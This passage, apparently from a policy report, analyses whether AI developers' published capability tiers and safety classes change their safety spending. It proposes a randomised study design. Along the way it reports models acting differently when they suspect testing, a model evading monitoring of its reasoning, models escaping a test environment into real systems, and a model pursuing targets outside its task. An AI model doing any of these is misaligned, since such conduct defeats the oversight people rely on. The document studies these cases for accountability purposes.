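The rating for Mythos 5 comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which gives it for Fable 5, the same underlying model with stricter safeguards. Escapes fell by more than 90% across the three models, while the rating got worse and then stayed the same. Anthropic said it raised the rating from very low to low because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had left it less certain. That is a reasonable ground for caution, and one test cannot measure all misalignment. Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than most recent Claude models to suspect that it was in a test, so its good result may partly reflect better behaviour under observation. Still, a manager who wanted a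 better rating could not have known from these reports how much improvement would be enough.

A rating can also stay the same while the risk rises. Anthropic described the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, quotes a later rating of very low, "but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 again rated the risk very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Readers who noticed these qualifications had some warning before Anthropic raised the rating to low in August.

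### Do higher classes bring extra duties?

OpenAI's reporting meets the conditions. Under its framework, a model rated Critical needs safeguards even when only the company's own staff use it. OpenAI encrypted Astra's stored files, monitored all of the model's work that involved tools, and required it to pass alignment tests before most staff could use it for programming. The company paused any work that did not comply.

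Duties like these give a developer a reason to stop just short of a threshold. Mowshowitz thinks it plausible that Anthropic did this with Mythos 5.2, weakening the model to keep its research speed-up below a factor of two. METR had tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

The evidence is weak, because developers change models between testing and release for many reasons. Anthropic would also have gained little from weakening the model, since it declared the threshold met in a stock-market filing the next day. The threshold covers any acceleration that the company will "observe or expect", so it is harder to avoid by weakening one model.

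### Can outsiders see safety spending?

In the testing example, customers could count the weeks that outside testers spent with a developer. Real system cards often name the testers, but from the name alone a customer can't tell whether METR, for example, had three days or three months with a model. In Astra's system card, OpenAI says that it now monitors all tool use by outside customers' copies of the model for misalignment, at "significant compute cost". The card gives no figure for this, but Constantin reported a figure of about 20 per cent for OpenAI's new monitoring.

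*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores thirteen companies out of 100 on whether they disclose specified facts about how they build, test and distribute a leading model. The researchers asked companies to submit their own reports and collected the information themselves for six that did not, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. They then let the companies respond.

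| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. The fall is partly due to new questions and new companies, but most companies scored in both years also did worse. Anthropic lost 5 points, Google 6, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29, half its 2024 score. Computing power for training was among the subjects companies disclosed least about, and without those figures outsiders cannot work out what share of a developer's computing goes to safety.

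These scores measure openness, so a company could score well and still be careless. They also depend partly on effort, since companies that wrote their own reports and worked more closely with the researchers scored considerably higher.

Wan and colleagues note that five major companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranked in the middle. They suggest these companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to seek a very high one. In the earlier five-developer example, an exact score raised everyone's effort because outsiders paid for every unit. If outsiders punish only the worst scores, an exact score works more like a low pass mark.

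Refusing requests is a costly safety measure, and customers can see for themselves how often a model does it. Suppose two developers' filters catch the same share of dangerous requests, but one also refuses 1 in 100 harmless requests and the other refuses 5 in 100. If every refused harmless request loses the same revenue, strict filtering costs the second developer five times as much, and a signal requires this kind of difference in costs.

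But customers cannot reliably judge a model's safety by how many requests it refuses. Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early use, though Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust. OpenAI made the GPT-6.2 models refuse more high-risk requests after finding that they resisted misuse less well than Astra.

Outsiders see little of what developers spend on safety, so developers probably spend less on it as a signal than the testing example assumes. A published class would then have less of this spending to replace. The main exceptions are release delays and outside reviews, which outsiders can observe.

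### Does a class change scrutiny or sales?

Dangerous capabilities affect who can use a model. OpenAI at first reserved Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions for a group of testers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two forms of one model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, but organisations must apply to use Mythos. In both cases the developer already knew about the danger and could have imposed the same limits without publishing a class.

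The effect of the label on sales is harder to find. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* reports that GPT-6.2 openly sold capabilities comparable to those OpenAI had limited to vetted security teams two weeks earlier. However, Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened the models' default limits, and that the models were less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. Security firms may therefore have lost some useful capability even though the models were sold widely.

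GPT-6.2 Astra costs software developers $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output (a token is a short piece of text). That is 20 per cent less than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI also rated Critical, and the same as Anthropic charges for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The Critical rating therefore did not force OpenAI to undercut Anthropic, but this is weak evidence, because prices also reflect costs and competition. A better test would compare orders before and after a model changed class, among customers whose access stayed the same.

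At least one public body reacted to the first Critical rating. On 4 September, the day after Astra's release, Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT (2026), warned technology organisations and security staff to prepare for a change in AI-driven attacks. The warning may lead possible victims to spend more on their own defences. It puts no direct pressure on OpenAI, whereas in the models discussed earlier, scrutiny always falls on the developer.

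### Are the classes comparable?

The cybersecurity ratings of GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5.2 show how hard it is to compare ratings from different developers. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, and ThaiCERT reports that it scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Mowshowitz describes Mythos 5.2's results on the same test as close to the maximum, yet Anthropic did not place that model in its second cybersecurity tier.

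Both companies could be right. OpenAI's Critical class requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws without step-by-step direction. Anthropic's second tier requires a model to run whole operations by itself, invent new attack methods and keep adapting to stay inside a target. A test on which both models score near the maximum can't show which is better at the harder tasks. A customer who saw only the two ratings might wrongly conclude that Mythos 5.2 was much less dangerous than the other model.

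Classes can also change meaning within one company. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic used updated thresholds for both automated AI research and new biological and chemical weapons. A finding of "not crossed" may therefore refer to different thresholds before and after the change.

The safety frameworks behind the classes are often vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 34 per cent for Anthropic to 8 per cent for Cohere, with a median of 18 per cent. The paper also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

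| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, so two companies could apply the same word to very different models. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, so if one company lowers its standards, another could lower its own and still report no added risk.

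Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, which may differ from what a company does. They focused more on whether a commitment existed than on how good it was, and some scores required judgement. The assessment also predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy. Even so, the low scores on risk tolerance are strong evidence against comparability, because a company that hasn't said how much risk it accepts can't place its classes on a common scale.

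### Is safety work cheaper where the classes demand it?

When scrutiny rises steadily with suspicion, reporting raises average safety spending only if safety work is cheaper for the developers that reporting exposes as high-risk than for others. None of the developers publishes enough about costs to show whether this is the case, but there are some clues in their frameworks and system cards.

The gap between 18 and 54 per cent suggests that many companies could improve by copying practices that others already use. Some of these practices would probably cost little. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and the median company scored zero on having an executive in charge of risk. But a capability class puts the most pressure on the companies with the most dangerous models. Anthropic, which scored highest of the twelve, may already have taken many of the cheap steps.

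Safety work can also cost less once a company has built its first strong safeguards. Anthropic reused its biological safeguards for Opus 5.5, and OpenAI protected the chat version of GPT-6.2 with safeguards equivalent to those on the other GPT-6.2 models. In the earlier example, the cost of safety work, k, was 2 for the high-risk developer and 1 for the low-risk one, and reporting lowered average work by 0.5 units. If reuse cuts the high-risk developer's k to 0.8, reporting raises average work by 0.25 units.

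New capabilities may raise costs again. According to OpenAI's November card, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading some monitoring of its written reasoning. OpenAI might have to replace that monitoring instead of reusing it, which would eliminate the cost advantage.

### Does anyone see only the class?

Most leading developers publish test results beside a model's class, so pure categorical disclosure is rare among them. These results show large differences between models in the same class. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra are both classed as Critical, but in a test on recently disclosed flaws in Google's Chrome browser and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5 per cent of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 31.5 per cent.

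In Anthropic's biology tests, graders estimated that reproducing participants' work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that neither model reached CB-2. No report from the exercise scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which supports that decision, but Mowshowitz asks what result would have changed it. Without an answer, readers can't tell how Anthropic gets from the scores to the class.

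The scores have weaknesses too. Wan and colleagues found that companies often explained their methods too briefly for outsiders to repeat the tests, and that none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's published results on a health test because it had set up the test incorrectly.

Many people will still learn only the class, from a headline or a colleague. Suppose 80 per cent of the outside reward depends on the class and 20 per cent on an exact score. In the five-developer example with a threshold at 6, the reward for crossing it falls from 3 to 2.4, and each unit of work earns an extra 0.2. The five developers then do 2.2, 3.2, 6, 6 and 7.2 units of safety work. The average is 4.92, compared with 4.8 when outsiders see only the class and 5.2 when all of them use the exact score.

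That small gain depends on scores that safety work can change. OpenAI published one such score for GPT-6 Astra, which resisted 99.79 per cent of attempts to mislead it with instructions hidden in outside content, up from 96.23 per cent. The share of attacks that succeeded therefore fell by about 94 per cent, but this improvement could not affect the model's Critical rating.

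## Has developers' safety spending moved with the tiers they report?

Answering this question properly would require knowing what each developer spent on safety before and after it reported a tier, but no leading developer appears to publish those figures. Anthropic's stock-market prospectus of 26 October 2026 put its computing and infrastructure costs at $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). These totals don't show safety spending separately.

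Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, has broken down the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Drawing partly on press reports, it estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research, $2.7 billion on computing for customers and $2.9 billion on staff in 2025, for a total of $9.7 billion. The staff figure would include both engineers who test safeguards and engineers who make the model faster.

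### What developers disclose about safety investment

The most specific staffing figure, now more than a year old, comes from Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which reports that 5.2 per cent of the company's employees work in security and "security-adjacent" roles. It doesn't give their number or pay, or a similar figure for people who work on alignment. Anthropic moved more than 100 employees to safety projects in late 2026, but the number already working on safety is unknown.

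The best figure for computing power is OpenAI's 20 per cent for monitoring. This is a percentage of the computing used to run the monitored models, not of the company's total, and OpenAI says it varies a lot between kinds of work. If those models used a tenth of the company's computing, monitoring would add 2 per cent to the total. Anthropic has been less specific about the filters it introduced with ASL-3, saying in its announcement only that they add a "moderate" amount of computing.

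Published research is easier to count. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, found 80 safety papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. The largest group, 31 papers, dealt with better ways of training models on human feedback. Such work also makes chatbots more useful, so a company might pay for it without concern for safety. None of the papers dealt with controlling a model that may already be misaligned. The count leaves out unpublished work and doesn't measure the effort behind each paper, which can range from a month's work to a year's work by a team. It also ends ten months before Anthropic first activated ASL-3.

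The public mostly knows only how long outside testing lasted, such as METR's three weeks at Anthropic. That doesn't show who paid or how much staff time the developer spent on it. Developers also report safeguards by number. Anthropic added more than 100 security controls for ASL-3, many of them standard practice at other security-conscious organisations, but didn't publish what they cost.

Release and training delays are the most visible investment. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, and Anthropic delayed a new model's training by more than a month. Neither company has said how much the lost time cost. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports, citing the prospectus, that Anthropic used its delay to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and other intellectual property from theft. This protection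 keeps a dangerous model away from criminals, but it also guards trade secrets, so only part of the cost would count as safety investment even if the total were known.

### Can safety grades stand in for spending?

The *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) is a possible substitute. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. The evidence covers 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the domain grades.

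| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | D | F | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F | D- |
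| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F | D- |

The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on competitors. The reviewers thought this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

The grades are based on 37 indicators of practices and openness. None is an amount of money, although one covers funding for outside researchers. The Future of Life Institute says it could not assess what companies invest in protecting model weights because they rarely disclose it. It also had to take companies' official reports as true, and often couldn't tell a company that does little from one that publishes little. Ten indicators concern information sharing, including whether a developer publishes the standing instructions it gives its models. Publishing those instructions costs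 almost nothing but can count towards the grade, while a large, secret security programme might not affect it.

Changes in the grades are no better a guide to changes in spending. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C on evidence that ended before the pauses and new controls of August. xAI's grade fell after an edition in which it did not return the survey, which may have lowered its score regardless of its spending. Without reliable evidence from accounts or grades, the best evidence comes from three episodes in which a developer changed its safeguards, its tier or its rules.

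### The safeguards behind ASL-3

Anthropic started preparing ASL-3 protections before it knew that any model needed them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its leading model in early 2025, fell well short of the threshold but did better than earlier models on tasks related to biological weapons. After releasing it, Anthropic decided that its next leading model would have stronger protections even if tests had not shown they were necessary. Anthropic announced that model, Claude Opus 4, on 22 May 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*).

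The new filters scan requests and answers in real time and block help with biological weapons. Anthropic also limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model weights, so a thief would need longer to copy them and would be easier to catch. An employee who wants access to the weights now needs a physical key, a stated reason and a colleague's approval.

The published label cannot have prompted the decision to build these protections, because the decision came first. Anthropic may have anticipated publication, but a more likely cause is its internal rule, which required ASL-3 for any model that the company could not show to be far enough below the threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its policy "did incentivize" it to develop stronger safeguards. This is direct testimony, but Anthropic was assessing its own policy.

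Capability also contributed, since better results in biology triggered the rule. Anthropic notes that some other companies introduced similar filters for biological weapons. They may have copied Anthropic, or they may have seen the same danger in their own models and would have acted anyway.

Even the rule's effect is hard to separate from the effect of publishing it. Anthropic had made its policy public in 2023, so outsiders could have noticed if the company broke it. The staffing figure may reflect this pressure. The policy anticipated that 5 to 10 per cent of employees would work on security, and Anthropic reported 5.2 per cent, just inside the range. Developers in the threshold model also did barely enough to qualify. However, this is one figure from one company, and "security-adjacent" is loose enough to allow a generous count.

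### OpenAI's Critical finding

OpenAI's changes in the summer of 2026 are easier to date, because the company explained them as they happened.

| Date | What OpenAI did | The reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| July | Paused the use of its leading models in research systems where they could run code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face attack |
| 7 August | Paused work on Astra that fell short of stricter security rules, and monitored all of Astra's work with tools | It could not rule out the Critical class |
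| By 18 August | Paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by reward) of models intended for release | On 18 August, the attack, the Astra finding and fast research progress; on 1 September, the attack |
| Until 28 August | Held back its largest planned training run | The run had to meet new safety and security requirements |
| 1 September | Announced that only a group of testers would at first get Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions | The Critical finding |

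The attack explains some of the spending that a tier cannot. After it, OpenAI began to monitor all reinforcement learning and testing that involved tools, for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Sol's rating was still only High. OpenAI also tightened the rules for Astra, which had played no part in the attack. When it found that Astra might be Critical, it also required monitoring of all that model's use with tools, not just its training and testing.

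OpenAI's internal rule also mattered. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the Preparedness Framework required the company to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by 18 August, so the same events led to both the new spending and the rewrite.

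The effect of publication is hardest to identify here. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra one night and announced it the next day, leaving almost no time to compare its behavior before and after the public knew. Publication may still have made it harder for the company to change course. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration that it planned to delay the release, and launching early after that would have been awkward.

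OpenAI says the stricter security brought "great cost and delays" to its research but gives no figure. Without one, outsiders can list what each cause seems to have added but can't tell which added the most.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In the third episode, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its protections fell behind its models. Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" when competitors were "blazing ahead".

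Anthropic itself gave three reasons. First, its models had come close to thresholds without clearly crossing them, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Second, the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, although Anthropic had met ASL-3 "at reasonable costs", it thought that the protections for higher levels might be impossible for one company. It cited a report by the policy research organisation RAND that describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily meet them, but decided that this would go against the purpose of the policy.

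The expected cost of safety work therefore changed the rule, whereas a study of disclosure would usually test whether the rule or the label changed spending. The threshold model used a fixed threshold, but a developer that writes its own policy can remove it.

There are no figures showing whether Anthropic's safety spending fell afterwards, but the company did continue to pause work. Besides the training delay, NDTV reports that it suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning after four models got out of a test environment and into real computer systems. The incident led to these pauses without a pledge requiring them, and nobody can say whether the old pledge would have made them longer.

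Investors may hear less about such costs than they should. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as playing down the company's willingness to accept real costs for safety. The prospectus does warn that pauses could delay revenue and leave Anthropic behind its rivals, so the way it presents that willingness may reflect that it was written for investors.

The new policy relies on public goals with target dates. Anthropic calls these goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and grades its own progress on them. It hopes the goals will push its staff as the old policy did. In October, Anthropic finished one goal nearly three months early. Publishing the goal may have motivated staff, or the company may have chosen an easy date.

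### Why a before-and-after comparison fails

Several things that could affect safety spending changed at OpenAI within weeks of each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its safety spending rose from $40 million a month in July to $70 million in September. The attack might have caused the whole $30 million increase, or it might have caused $10 million of it, with the internal rule adding $15 million and publication $5 million. One increase at one company fits both explanations equally well.

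Growth also makes it harder to tell whether a reported tier affected safety spending. If Anthropic had always devoted 5 per cent of its computing and infrastructure costs to safety, that amount would have risen from about $117 million in the first half of 2025 to about $448 million in the first half of 2026. Because the company activated ASL-3 near the end of the earlier period, the $331 million increase could be mistaken for an effect of the label, even though it came from growth alone. Comparing safety's share of spending would avoid this mistake, but a developer that doubled its safety budget while its other costs quadrupled would then appear to care less about safety.

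Developers also act before they publish. If Anthropic spent most heavily on its filters in the months before it released Opus 4, and less once they worked, a comparison around the release date would make the label appear to have reduced spending. The rules also change. Anthropic lists three further versions of its policy between April and May 2026, and a fourth followed in July.

### A study that could separate the causes

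To find the effect of publication, researchers need to compare developers that all know their own tiers and follow their own rules, but only some of which make their tiers public. A regulator could set up this comparison. Every developer would test its models as usual and report the resulting tier to the regulator in confidence. The regulator would then choose at random which developers must publish their tiers at once and which must wait a year. Starting a year before anyone published, every developer would also send the regulator confidential quarterly spending figures, using a common definition of safety investment.

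Suppose average annual safety spending, with the first year set at 100, then developed as follows.

| Group | Year before publication begins | Following year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes at once | 100 | 160 | +60 |
| Publishes a year later | 100 | 140 | +40 |

The estimated effect of publication is 20, the difference between the first group's rise of 60 and the second group's rise of 40. The second group's spending rose without publication because its models became more capable, its budgets grew and it saw the same incidents in the news. A before-and-after study of the first group alone would put the effect at 60. Researchers could be more confident in the estimate of 20 if the second group caught up by about 20 once it began to publish.

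They would also have to compare developers separately by tier. In the scrutiny models, trusted reports raise spending at high-risk developers and lower it at low-risk ones, so an average effect of zero could result from an increase of 30 in one group and a fall of 30 in the other. Measuring the effect of internal rules would take a second experiment that varied the duties attached to a class while keeping publication the same.

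Existing laws do not provide this comparison. California's reporting duties began on the same day for every large developer, and those companies sell the same models in other states, so there is no similar group that the law didn't affect. The law also doesn't require developers to report tiers or spending figures.

The design's main weakness is that it has few developers to compare. Suppose there were twelve, six in each group, and the growth in a developer's spending typically differed from its group's average by 30 points. Chance alone would often produce a gap of 17 points between the groups. A 20-point effect would be hard to distinguish from chance, and the study could reliably detect an effect only if publication added roughly 50 points. Collecting several years of quarterly data would help, as would including smaller developers, though they may respond differently from the developers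 whose models are most dangerous.

Publication could also look less effective than it was if developers in the second group read the first group's reports and spent more in response, because the gap between the groups would shrink. Developers that knew their turn was coming might also prepare early, as restaurants in some Los Angeles cities may have done. Drawing the lots shortly before publication began would give them less time to do so.

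A company could inflate its reported safety spending by moving ordinary computer security into its safety budget. Auditors could check a sample of the accounts, and the regulator could also run a standard attack on each developer's models. OpenAI has used a test of this kind, placing tempting targets outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its normal safeguards, went after them in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did.

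The strongest objection is ethical, because keeping a Critical rating secret for a year would deny banks and hospitals a warning they could have used to strengthen their defences. The regulator could let developers publish the highest classes immediately and delay only the rest, but the study would then provide the least evidence about the models that could do the most harm.
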